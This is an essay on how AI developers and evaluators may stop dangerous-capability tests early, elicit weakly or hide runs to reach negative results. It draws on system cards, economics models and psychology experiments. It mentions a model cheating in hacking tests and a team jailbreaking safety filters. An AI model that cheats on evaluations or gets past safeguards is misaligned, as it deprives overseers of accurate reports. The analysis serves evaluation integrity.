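# Motivated and optional stopping in AI capability tests when the evaluator gains from a negative result

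## What it means to finish testing a model for a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model can do something that would cause severe harm in the wrong hands, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a new model. Government institutes and specialist firms also run them, often on early copies that the company supplies. The tests have no natural end, because the testers could always try another prompt, give the model another tool or buy another day of computing time. At some point a person decides that the team has done enough and records the result. This decision matters most when the result is negative, meaning that the testers report that they did not find the capability or that it lies below some threshold.

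Such a report matters because companies have tied release decisions to it. A release gate is a rule that lets a company release a model, or release it with lighter safeguards, only if a stated capability is below a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" in some area of risk needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let Anthropic deploy a model if it was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026, but by then the idea had spread into law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks of this kind as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU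 AI Act.

### One test, from the tasks to the release

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) is the safety report for a family of three models. It rates the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity but below Critical. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

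OpenAI's staff first had to choose the tasks. One set was "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI picked 63 that an earlier model had seldom solved, and Sol scored 96.7%, so the puzzles could no longer measure the limit of its ability. Another set, CVE-Bench, contains 40 tasks built on real flaws in web applications. The engineers had trouble moving it onto their own systems and ran only 34, with three attempts at each. An attempt is one run of a model on one task with a fixed method and budget. The six missing tasks probably made no difference, since CVE-Bench bears on the High threshold and OpenAI placed Sol above that anyway.

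The harder question was whether Sol was Critical, and OpenAI relied chiefly on an internal test called VulnLMP to answer it. Sol spent days at a time looking for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers, while people supervised and redirected the campaigns. It found real memory bugs and in some cases gained some control over the program it was attacking, but it never produced a complete working exploit. Because the test was internal, OpenAI also decided when the campaigns had gone on long enough. It then applied its verdict on Sol to the two smaller models because they had done worse than Sol on other tests.

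Outside organizations also tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges against current, off-the-shelf software and devices. Irregular used the rate from whichever agent set-up did best, and it limited its conclusions to the configuration it had tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Sol ten attempts at each of two simulated networks. Sol completed a 32-step attack on the first network in seven of its ten attempts. It never finished the second, which had more security hardening, though it reached step 21 of 23 in three attempts. Nobody knows whether it would have finished with more attempts.

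The results then went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of internal safety leaders. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend deployment or ask for further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. So everyone who could still have asked for more testing was part of the company that was about to release the model.

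### Why a failure proves less than a success

OpenAI called its results "a lower bound" on what the models can do, since more prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. That fits poorly with its statement that the tests "rule out" the Critical level for Sol. Its public announcement made the narrower claim that Sol had not produced a full exploit on its own "under the conditions tested".

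If a model legitimately breaks into a system even once, it can break into that system, however often it fails afterwards. If it never succeeds, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found how to elicit it, and the logs can look identical in both cases. A negative result therefore supports only the narrower claim that the testers did not elicit the capability. If the model does have the capability, the result is a false negative.

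Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some common techniques. Testers write prompts that make the model plan or break up the task, give it a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, or place the model in a scaffold, which is software that guides it through repeated rounds of work. They can also have several copies of the model criticise one another, or train the model further on the kind of task being tested. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

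Barnett and Thiergart (2024) concluded in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that current tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper one, because testers have no principled way of telling whether their elicitation was as good as it could be. In their example, which is now old, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws in a benchmark of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a similar case that researchers discovered only after release, in which a system consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code.

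The asymmetry between success and failure has limits, because a success is evidence of a capability only if the model did not cheat. AISI saw Sol try to cheat in 12% of samples in its hacking tests, and METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete alone, found so much cheating by Sol that it did not regard its own estimate as robust. A genuine success may also fall short of what a threshold describes. Irregular saw Sol find serious, previously unknown flaws in a database system and several current phones, but OpenAI did not rate it Critical because that level requires success against many hardened systems.

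Barnett and Thiergart accept that, where the worry is misuse by people, testers can learn something from finding nothing if they reliably search harder than any attacker. They think current testing is far from that standard. It is still the right basis for judging a negative result, which is about as informative as the testers' search was thorough compared with the search an attacker would make. On this measure the July verdict on Sol has held up reasonably well. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two later OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while Sol did not solve it in any attempt.

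### Three decisions that all look like stopping

A test that "stopped" can mean that the evaluator stopped repeating attempts with one method, stopped looking for better methods, or stopped checking a result. These decisions go wrong in different ways and need different remedies.

If the prompt, the tools and the token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write before it is cut off) stay the same, the evaluator only decides how many times to try. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 73% chance of failing three attempts in a row and about a 4% chance of failing thirty in a row. Statistical stopping rules deal with this decision, and some stay valid no matter when the evaluator chooses to stop.

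The model can also end an attempt by giving up, and its judgment about when to do so is poor. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) studied hacking agents that restart from their own written summaries, which sometimes claimed that a step in the attack was impossible. DeepSeek agents later achieved 10.6% of the steps they had called impossible, compared with 21.8% for the same steps in runs without such a claim. For MiMo agents, the figures were 13.7% and 28.7%. This is only an association, since a run that is going badly may also produce more pessimistic summaries. But across the two models, agents later did what their summaries had called impossible in 61 cases, so an evaluator should not rely on the model's claim that a task is hopeless.

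Running more attempts cannot make up for ending the search for better methods. If a model has no chance of succeeding with a certain prompt and set of tools, it will fail every time, whether evaluators run three attempts or a thousand. Evaluators have to build a better scaffold, train the model further or raise the budget. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a hardened browser, with up to 64 subagents and no hints. The first working exploit came after 29 hours, so the experts would have recorded a failure if they had limited the run to a day. A minimum search effort guards against ending the search too early by setting the methods, budgets and staff time that evaluators must use before they may report a negative result.

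Finishing a test also means checking why attempts failed. The reason is often unrelated to the model, such as a tool crashing or the grading program rejecting a correct answer. OpenAI dropped one of its older tests of AI research ability partly because a review had found problems in it that nobody could have solved under the test conditions. Under AISI's protocol, researchers are to look for egregious failures and fix them. Each repair takes time, and someone has to decide which failures look odd enough to justify that time.

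Evaluators also check successes. After Astra's first browser exploit, OpenAI's experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. This check was justified, but if evaluators examine only successes this closely, they will catch the bugs that produce false successes and miss those that produce false failures. A test plan written before anyone sees the results can require the same checks for successes and failures, and a person with no stake in the outcome can decide when the checking is finished.

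### Getting a negative result by doing less

Most of what scientists know about bad stopping comes from the opposite situation, in which the researcher wants a positive result. A researcher who hopes that a drug works checks the data after every few patients, continues while there is no effect, and stops as soon as one appears. This is optional stopping, which means letting the results so far decide when to stop collecting data. Each extra look is another chance for the effect to appear by luck, so the rate of false positives rises. The researcher has to keep collecting data to get the wrong answer, and the usual remedy is to fix the number of patients in advance.

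An evaluator who gains from a negative result has an easier time than the drug researcher, because doing less is often enough to get it. The evaluator can make fewer attempts, use a weaker scaffold, set a shorter time limit, or not look again at strange failures. None of this requires peeking at the results. An evaluator could write down a plan for three attempts with a poor prompt, follow it exactly, and honestly report that the model failed. A fixed plan solves the drug researcher's problem of stopping when the results look good, but it doesn't solve this one unless it also requires enough effort.

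Stopping at the first success ruins a drug trial, but it is mostly harmless when the question is whether a model can do something at all. The success rate from such a series would be too high, so it should not be reported as an estimate of the model's reliability. The more worrying case is stopping while the answer is still no. Motivated stopping is stopping sooner when the current answer is the one the evaluator wants, whether or not the evaluator notices.

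An early stop is not necessarily a sign of bad faith. Showing that a test stopped too early does not show that the timing depended on the results, and showing that the evaluator stopped for gain takes further evidence. OpenAI's CVE-Bench test was missing six tasks, but the reason it gave, trouble with the infrastructure, is unrelated to how the model was scoring. Irregular ran slightly different numbers of challenges on different models because it did not always have the devices. Staff also have other work, computing time costs money, and launches have dates, so an honest team with a small budget can produce the same false negative as a dishonest one.

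OpenAI kept testing its model Astra after alarming early results. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it announced that after a few days of testing it could not rule out Critical capability, and it tightened its controls before the evaluation was complete. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that Astra was Critical and acknowledged that parts of its development and release had slipped by several weeks. This is good evidence that a company will go on testing when early results are alarming, but much weaker evidence about what happens when they are reassuring, which is when stopping is most tempting.

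## What an evaluator gains by stopping at a negative result

How tempting it is to stop depends on what each possible result would cost the party that decides. Anyone who designs a capability test, or has to judge a finished one, should write these costs down first, because they vary a great deal from one threshold to the next. For a developer that tests its own model under a strict release gate, the list looks like this:

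| | The model lacks the capability | The model has the capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers report a negative result** | The developer releases on schedule with light safeguards | The developer releases on schedule, and any harm comes later and falls mostly on other people |
| **Testers report the capability** | The developer pays for safeguards or a delay that nobody needed | The developer pays for safeguards or a delay, and other people avoid the harm |

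Reporting the capability costs the developer money immediately, whether or not the report is right. A false negative costs it nothing unless someone uses the capability to do harm, investigators trace the harm to the model, and the developer has to pay. Suppose reporting would cost $300 million in delay and safeguards, and the developer sees a 2% chance that a false negative will lead to an incident it has to pay for. Reporting would then make financial sense only if the incident would cost the developer more than $15 billion. These figures are invented, but a real developer would also be weighing a certain, immediate cost against an uncertain, later one. Any damage beyond what the company could pay would fall on others.

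In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that companies design their own evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch, and shorten adversarial testing when competitors are close. Williams and Scurrell give no data on how often this happens. The incentive is better documented, because someone who worked under it has described it.

### Pressure under Anthropic's old policy

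Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, explained his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post written in his own name. The old policy, as people generally understood it, would have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers once a model crossed either of two thresholds. CBRN-4 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI R&D-5 concerned models that could dramatically speed up AI development. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such strong protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

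So declaring that a model had crossed the line could have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky also thought it would do the public little good, because of what he calls the "grey zone", where a company may lose the ability to show that its model is safe long before it can convince others that the model is dangerous. Anthropic had been in that position with biological weapons since its precautionary decision of May 2025. He thought a company that paused on such evidence would mostly look as if it were crying wolf.

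He reports feeling "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable calls. GovAI lists the same problem among the justifications for the new policy, noting that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a higher threshold had been crossed because doing so would trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause.

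Karnofsky's account is good evidence that the motive existed, because he was close to the decisions and the admission is unflattering to his employer. But he had been pushing for the change for a year, and the account supports his case for it. He also describes pressure on the company's judgments about risk in general and doesn't mention any test that ended early.

The new policy removes most of what caused the pressure. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause and turned the strictest security requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. It now publishes Risk Reports, which are meant to describe the risk, whatever its level, rather than prove that the company has met a standard. Karnofsky expects people to find it easier to be honest in these reports when a bad conclusion has no extreme consequences. The policy gives a different main reason for the change, arguing that if one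 developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe.

### What the critics objected to

One reader who replied to Karnofsky argued that the pressure came from the conflict between commercial success and safety, which will grow as models improve, and that Anthropic had removed the consequences but left the conflict in place. If staff felt pressed to misstate the risk, the reader added, that should cast doubt on the company's ability to govern itself. The reader also complained that Anthropic had found red lines hard to define and had responded by giving them up. Another said that at least one company should be committed to proving that its risks are low, since otherwise releasing models without such proof becomes normal practice. A third was astonished that so few people had mentioned how much money Anthropic's leaders stood to make.

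Karnofsky answered that he had been describing psychological pressure, such as reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives. He did not think it showed a failure of governance. He also rejected the idea that stricter commitments are always less reckless.

Karnofsky's answer concedes a good deal to his critics about when testing stops. A researcher may stop early without orders from above, just to avoid being the person whose extra week of work halts the company. But the critics' position also has a problem, because a heavier penalty for finding a capability gives evaluators more reason not to look for one. Both sides agree that the pressure was real. Karnofsky wants to reduce the penalty so that people inside the company can judge honestly, while a reader who wants to keep the penalty has to take the judgment away from the people who would suffer from it.

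GovAI cautiously sided with Karnofsky after a rather negative first reaction. Its reviewers had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company will pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. If he is right, a negative result would not have spared Anthropic a pause of several years, but it would still have saved the company from publicly breaking its own rule.

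### The limit when every result is public

Economists have studied how much a party can gain by choosing when testing stops. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005), later published as *Influence through ignorance* (2007), considers two people with conflicting interests. One controls how much evidence is collected, and the other acts on it. All evidence becomes public immediately, so the first person cannot lie about it or hide it, and can influence the second only by choosing when to stop. A university press release, *Too much information?* (2008), gives the example of a drug company that must publish all its studies. If early trials show no short-term side effects, the company may decide not to run follow-up trials.

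Suppose an audience thinks there is a 60% chance that a model lacks some dangerous capability, and will accept release once it is 95% sure. The evaluator wants to get it to 95%. Each result moves the audience's belief up or down, but a rational audience cannot expect the results to move it in a particular direction on average, or it would have changed its mind already. So its final belief, averaged over all the ways the test might go, must equal 60%. If that belief ends at 95% with probability *q*, and otherwise ends somewhere between zero and 95%, then 0.95 × *q* is at most 0.60, so *q* is at most 0.60/0.95, or about 63%.

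The chance of a false negative follows from this. When the audience is rightly 95% sure, 5% of the models that get this far have the capability. They make up at most 5% of 63%, or 3.2%, of all models. Since 40% of all models have the capability, a model that has it passes at most 3.2/40 of the time, or 7.9%. Brocas and Carrillo's formula gives the same figure. If *p* is the initial belief that the capability is absent and *b* is the belief that the audience demands, the highest chance of passing a model that has the capability is

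*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)/*b*.

An evaluator reaches this limit by stopping as soon as the belief hits 95% and otherwise testing until the capability is beyond doubt. If it always tested until the truth was clear, it would get a negative result 60% of the time. Control over stopping adds 3.2 percentage points, all of them false negatives.

| Initial belief that the capability is absent | Belief the audience demands | Highest chance of an accepted negative result | Highest chance if the model has the capability |
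|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 32% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 95% | 63% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 95% | 95% | 47% |
| 60% | 80% | 75% | 38% |
| 60% | 99% | 61% | 1.5% |

The audience's initial belief matters as much as its standard. An audience that is already 90% sure a model lacks the capability will accept nearly half of the models that have it, because it needs little further evidence. If the audience's belief starts above the standard, the evaluator doesn't need to test.

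Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, add the cost of testing and an approver with varying powers. They call the approver the "evaluator" and the tester the "informer". Their main case is drug regulation in the United States, where companies could once decide when to sell a drug. Congress strengthened the Food and Drug Administration in 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, and again in 1962 after thalidomide. If the approver can only accept or refuse, the tester stops as soon as the evidence is just good enough for approval. As the tester's costs shrink towards zero, it does as well as a tester who could design any test, so in the example above even that freedom would not beat 63%.

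An approver who can ask for more evidence sets a higher standard, but the tester then gives up sooner when results are unfavorable. This is a loss in drug regulation, because good drugs never reach patients. It is less serious for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that gives up can usually treat the model as capable and add safeguards. Suppose that testing is expensive and the evaluator in the example gives up when the audience's belief that the capability is absent falls to 20%. Its chance of a negative result drops from 63% to 53%, and the chance that a model with the capability gets a negative result drops from 7.9% to 6.7%. However, 16% of models without the capability also get safeguards.

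Brocas and Carrillo's own model includes a middle option, which makes things worse for the audience. In AI terms, the developer most wants to release with light safeguards, would settle for releasing with heavy ones, and least wants to hold the model back. Suppose the audience insists on holding it back once its belief that the capability is absent falls below 20%. If the developer values a release with heavy safeguards at more than about a fifth (0.20/0.95) of a release with light ones, its best plan is to stop testing when that belief reaches 95% or falls to 20%, just before the evidence would force it to hold the model back. On average, the audience then does no better than if it had demanded heavy safeguards at the start and seen no results.

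Evidence about a dangerous capability does not always arrive in the small steps that these models assume. One genuine attack can establish the capability at once, so a developer cannot count on stopping just before a positive result. But much of the evidence is gradual, such as partial progress through a simulated network, and from it the developer can anticipate a positive result.

The limit also depends on the audience knowing how strong the evidence from each result is. Suppose the audience believes that a model with the capability would succeed in one attempt out of ten. If it starts out 60% sure that the model lacks the capability, it needs 25 failures in a row to become 95% sure, and a capable model has a 7% chance of producing them. But suppose the evaluator used such a poor scaffold that a capable model would succeed only once in a hundred attempts. That model has a 78% chance of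 failing 25 times in a row. The evaluator has disclosed every attempt and still misled the audience, because the audience thought the test was stronger than it was. Publishing every result therefore guards against selective stopping but not against weak elicitation, unless outsiders can also judge the methods.

Brocas and Carrillo also assume that both sides start out knowing equally little. But a developer's staff may have used a model for weeks before the formal tests begin, and may already suspect what more testing would find. In that case the decision to stop is itself a clue, and it should make the audience more suspicious.

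### What changes when runs can be hidden

The limit does not apply to an evaluator that can hide runs. Suppose the audience needs 25 failures, and the evaluator has a good scaffold with which the model succeeds one time in ten. The evaluator can keep running attempts, leave out the successes, and report the first 25 failures. This takes about 28 attempts on average and always works. If the audience believes it has seen every run, the chance of a false negative rises from 7% to 100%. The evaluator may not think of this as cheating, because it could regard the successful runs as trials of the set-up or blame them on a bug.

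A developer with many models can also get around a limit without hiding anything. If a test wrongly passes 5% of dangerous models, about one in twenty will get through, however many the developer submits. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that this gives developers who know the error rate a reason to train and submit many borderline models whenever the cost is worth it. The same reasoning applies to many versions of a single model.

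A suspicious audience can recover some of what it loses. Brocas and Carrillo show that the person in control gains nothing by withholding evidence if it is verifiable and the audience treats anything missing as bad news. Henry and Ottaviani add the condition that the approver must see how long the research lasted. This suggests that AI developers should publish the total number of attempts and the time spent on a test, including runs they set aside as pilots, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether anything is missing.

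If the evaluator hides how many tests it ran, the audience can still demand more evidence. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) studies an agent who runs tests in secret and hides the unfavorable results. The agent can persuade a rational decision maker by showing enough favorable results, as long as each one is sufficiently informative. But if the agent can show only a limited number of results and has too much at stake, no report will persuade the decision maker. A short list of failed attacks should therefore count for little when a very valuable release depends on it.

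In *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Herresthal (2022) considers a decision maker who may keep or withdraw a product. Hidden testing benefits the tester only if the decision maker is already sufficiently inclined to keep the product. In an earlier version of the paper (2020), Herresthal finds that a tester whose work is fully observable may still stop when more tests could benefit both the tester and the decision maker.

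All these results depend on an audience that reasons well, and real audiences do so only in part. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which some people chose which evidence to show to others. Most of the theory's qualitative predictions held up, though a minority of senders revealed more than predicted. But some receivers partly ignored that the evidence had been selected. Readers of a safety report who make the same mistake will believe a negative result more than they should.

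### Reasons to report a capability

Developers also have reasons to find capabilities, including liability. Henry and Ottaviani mention that a company might suffer legal or reputational losses from a bad product, but they leave these losses out of their main model to keep it simple. In the invented example at the start of this section, stopping would be less attractive if the company were more likely to have to pay damages, or if the damages were larger. Liability is the weakest deterrent for the rarest and worst events, where the company could pay only a small part of the damage.

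Reputation depends on whether anyone else can find out. Brocas and Carrillo extend their model to an audience that can pay to learn the truth itself. The evaluator then has to provide enough evidence that the audience has no reason to investigate. In the symmetric version of their model, with a standard of 95%, suppose investigating costs the audience 2% of what the middle option is worth to it. The evaluator must now bring the audience to 98% confidence instead of 95%, and the highest chance of a false negative falls from 7.9% to 2.9%. According to USC, where both economists work, competition between sources of information can weaken the effect and sometimes remove it. Outside testers such as Irregular and AISI provide this competition for AI models, but only if they get enough access and time to find what the developer missed.

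A dangerous capability can also help sell a model. Companies that defend computer networks want a model that finds serious flaws, so a developer that reports strong hacking skills is also advertising its model. Reporting that a model can help novices make biological weapons has much less sales value, because that ability has no legitimate buyers, although related skills in biology do. Where the sales value is high, the developer may even be biased towards a positive result, stopping at the first impressive success and checking less carefully whether it was genuine.

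A developer also has much less to lose by admitting a capability once it has built the safeguards. Under its new policy, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, known as ASL-3, whatever its competitors do. It therefore has little left to gain from a test showing that its strongest models fall short of that threshold.

### From missing capabilities to sufficient safeguards

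Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had generally said that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. By late summer 2025, all four accepted that their strongest models might have them, and based the case for release on safeguards. Anthropic had turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May, and says that some other companies have since adopted similar filters. These filters are classifiers, separate programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Security measures are meant to stop criminals from stealing the model and running it without the filters.

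This change reduced the reward for ending a biology test early, at least for flagship models, and was probably good for honest testing. A company that already assumes a model has the capability has less need to prove that it doesn't. But the company's case now depends on a different negative result, that testers could not get past the safeguards, and that result also depends on how long they try.

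The discussion below Karnofsky's post gives a small example of how stopping early can produce a negative result. A member of a team that had attacked Anthropic's filters admitted that the team's first announcement was wrong, because it had obtained instructions for a chemical weapon and Anthropic's claim covered only biological ones. The team later developed a general method that got past the biological filters too, in around 40 person-hours, and Anthropic fixed the weakness once the team reported it. Another reader noted that AISI had published a procedure for finding a universal jailbreak, one method that gets past the filters on many different questions, which had taken many months of work. A company that had stopped testing after 20 hours could have honestly reported that its filters held.

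### Where a negative result still pays

The incentive remains wherever a developer would still have to do something expensive if it found the capability. One example is deciding whether a smaller model needs filters. Filters cost money to run and sometimes block harmless requests. Karnofsky describes staff handling customer complaints and deciding on requests for exemptions. If a test shows that a cheaper model is not dangerous enough to need filters, the developer avoids these problems and expenses on every copy it sells. Testers are also likely to spend less time on smaller models. OpenAI, for example, applied its verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol to two weaker models.

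GovAI warns that if a company may go ahead when its model adds little to the risk from competitors' models, it has a reason to argue that the increase is small even when it is not. Anthropic's new policy allows such arguments but requires the board of directors and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any Risk Report that partly relies on one. Their approval is a check on the conclusion, but the directors still depend on staff to tell them how hard the testers looked for dangerous capabilities.

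Law can also bring back a penalty that a company has removed from its own policy. One of Karnofsky's critics pointed to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which a developer may go ahead only if it determines that its model's systemic risks are acceptable. The developer makes that determination itself, and a negative test result makes it much easier to reach.

An evaluator probably gains most from stopping at a negative result at the higher thresholds, where existing safeguards are not enough. The size of that gain now differs between companies. Anthropic has reduced what it must do after a positive result. If a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research, the company must pursue the relevant goals on its published list, but it does not have to pause. It has also raised the threshold. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to argue in detail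 that the risks were acceptable once a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The higher threshold makes a negative result easier to get even if no one stops a test early.

OpenAI still loses valuable time when it declares a model Critical. Astra's delay of several weeks was far shorter than the years Karnofsky feared for Anthropic, but it matters in a race between companies that release new models every few months. The delay also gives a rough idea of how much time OpenAI saved in July by finding that Sol was not Critical, based on a test whose length it had chosen itself.

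## Evidence that people stop sooner when the answer suits them

A developer with a strong reason to stop testing early may still not do it. Researchers have looked for this behavior by observing how people gather evidence in laboratory experiments and by searching published studies for signs of it.

The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published one of the early experiments in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes a summary of it by the psychologist Dan Gilbert. Ditto and Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color.

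People who hoped the test strip would turn green waited much longer before they accepted the result. Those for whom an unchanged strip was good news accepted it sooner. The strip stayed the same for both groups, and each person had to decide how long to keep watching. An evaluator who watches a model fail has to make much the same decision.

In another experiment, Ditto and Lopez gave people damning information about a student, one card at a time, and let them stop once they were sure how intelligent the student was. People who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something good.

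### Bad news is often surprising news

The result with the strip has another possible explanation. Most people who feel healthy don't expect to have a dangerous deficiency, so a result showing one is surprising as well as unwelcome, and it makes sense to be slower to believe a surprising result. Suppose 5% of people have the deficiency and one strip in ten is faulty and never changes color. If green means healthy, a person who sees no change has only a 34% chance of being ill, because a faulty strip is the more likely explanation. If no change means healthy, a person who sees no change has a 99.5% chance of being well. These figures are invented, but with any similar ones a neutral person would also wait longer in the first case.

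Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019) raise this problem in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, with the example of patients who seek a second opinion after bad news, and they designed an experiment to avoid it. Participants watched telephones and televisions pass along a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a telephone or a television factory. Each factory mostly made its own product but sometimes made the other. Every participant had "invested" in one type of factory. They gained points if they were in that type and lost points if they were in the other, whatever they answered. They also gained points for a correct answer and lost points for a wrong one. Participants therefore could not gain by giving the answer they hoped was true, and they could watch for as long as they liked before answering.

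In one experiment, 84 participants judged whether they were in a factory they wanted to be in or one they didn't. They stopped sooner, and on weaker evidence, when they concluded that they were in the one they wanted. They mistook an unwanted factory for a wanted one 31% of the time and made the opposite mistake 25% of the time. The experimenters found the same pattern in a second group of 92 people.

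Gesiarz and colleagues then looked for the source of the bias using a drift-diffusion model, which treats a judgment as a running total of evidence that moves up or down until it reaches one of two lines. A person could be biased because the total starts closer to the line for the answer they want, or because it moves faster when that answer is true. The version of the model that fitted best included both effects. The shift in starting point was tiny, at 0.512 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral, and appeared in 62% of participants. The difference in speed appeared in 87%.

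These two kinds of bias need different remedies. A head start matters less as evidence comes in, so requiring more attempts would mostly fix it. But when a person gives extra weight to welcome evidence, the error can grow with more evidence. An evaluator with this second bias could run hundreds of attempts and still reach the wrong answer by scoring each half-finished attack as a failure, unless a fixed scoring rule leaves little to judgment.

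### Stopping when more evidence is free

Participants in the factory game could hope for a particular answer but gained nothing by giving it. Chen and Heese (2020) added a gain in *Fishing for Good News*, so of these experiments, theirs is the closest to the position of an evaluator who profits from a particular test result. They asked 496 people, nearly all students, to choose between two options, x and y, without knowing which one would cost a stranger 4 euros. For 250 of them, chosen at random, x also paid the chooser 1.25 euros. The other 246 earned nothing extra from either option. Everyone knew at the start that x had a 35% chance of being the harmless one.

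Before choosing, people could draw balls from a computerized box of 100. If x was harmless, 60 of the balls were white, and if it was harmful, 40 were. After each draw, the screen showed the updated probability that x was harmful. The median person drew five balls, although draws were free and 100 of them, enough for near certainty, took about 30 seconds.

The chance to earn money changed when people stopped. When most of the balls so far suggested that x was harmful, people who could earn money from x were 25% less likely to stop at any given point than people who could not, and when most suggested that x was harmless, they were 15% more likely to stop. The difference between the two situations is statistically significant, but the 15% is less certain because it combines two estimates and the significance test applies to the difference.

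Confusion is unlikely to be the cause, because the two figures were larger, at 32% and 27%, among people who scored above the median on a short reasoning test. Chen and Heese found no significant effect among people below the median, though this doesn't prove that the two halves differed. If the result carries over to AI capability tests, hiring cleverer evaluators will not remove the bias.

In the group that could earn money, 68% of choices left the stranger unharmed, compared with 73% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen and Heese estimate that the first group's figure would have been 62% if that group had gathered information the way the second did. The starting odds were against x, so people who wanted to choose it had to look for evidence in its favor, and some found evidence against it. In the published version, Chen and Heese (2026) also find no evidence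 that the selfish motive made things worse for others.

This result depends on what people assume at the start. An evaluator who must start by presuming that a model is dangerous may test more because they want a negative result. One who is free to presume it is safe can skip testing. In Chen and Heese's experiment, 26 people who could earn money from x drew no balls. Of these, 25 took the money, although x was then almost twice as likely as not to cost the stranger 4 euros.

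People with money at stake were more likely than others to continue after bad news, so OpenAI's continued testing of Astra doesn't show that it was neutral. OpenAI's eventual reporting of the capability is better evidence of honesty.

### When the bias weakens or has another cause

Good news alone may not be enough to bias people. In the 2024 working paper *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, more than 1,500 participants judged news about matters such as cancer survival rates, infant mortality and other people's happiness. They had no personal stake in the answers, and they did not trust good news more than bad. The experiment measured how much people believed the news, not when they stopped looking for more, so it is only indirect evidence about stopping. It gives some reason to think that a tester who merely hopes a model is safe is less at risk of bias than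 one whose job or bonus depends on it.

People can also search for evidence in a biased way when their only incentive is to be right. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* describes a task in which participants made a visual judgment, then gathered more information before a final choice. They looked more at the option they had already picked, especially if they were confident, and so tended to stick with it even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenter controlled what they saw. A safety team that has predicted that its model will fall below a threshold could have the same bias, even if no release depends on the answer. Evidence that the team's search favored the answer it expected would therefore not show that money motivated the team.

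Fear can instead make people quicker to accept an unwelcome answer. In a later version of the factory game, reported in *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, people who felt threatened needed less evidence than others to conclude that they were in the unwanted factory. The threat did not change how much evidence they needed for the welcome conclusion. Evaluators who test a model just after a serious incident might likewise be quicker to call it dangerous.

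### Checking only the unwelcome results

*The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) argued that people tend to arrive at the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct justifications that seem reasonable. Evaluators of AI models have plenty of such justifications for checking a success but accepting a failure. It is sensible to check a success, as OpenAI did with Astra's first browser exploit. A failure looks ordinary because models often fail, and finding a broken tool takes an engineer an afternoon.

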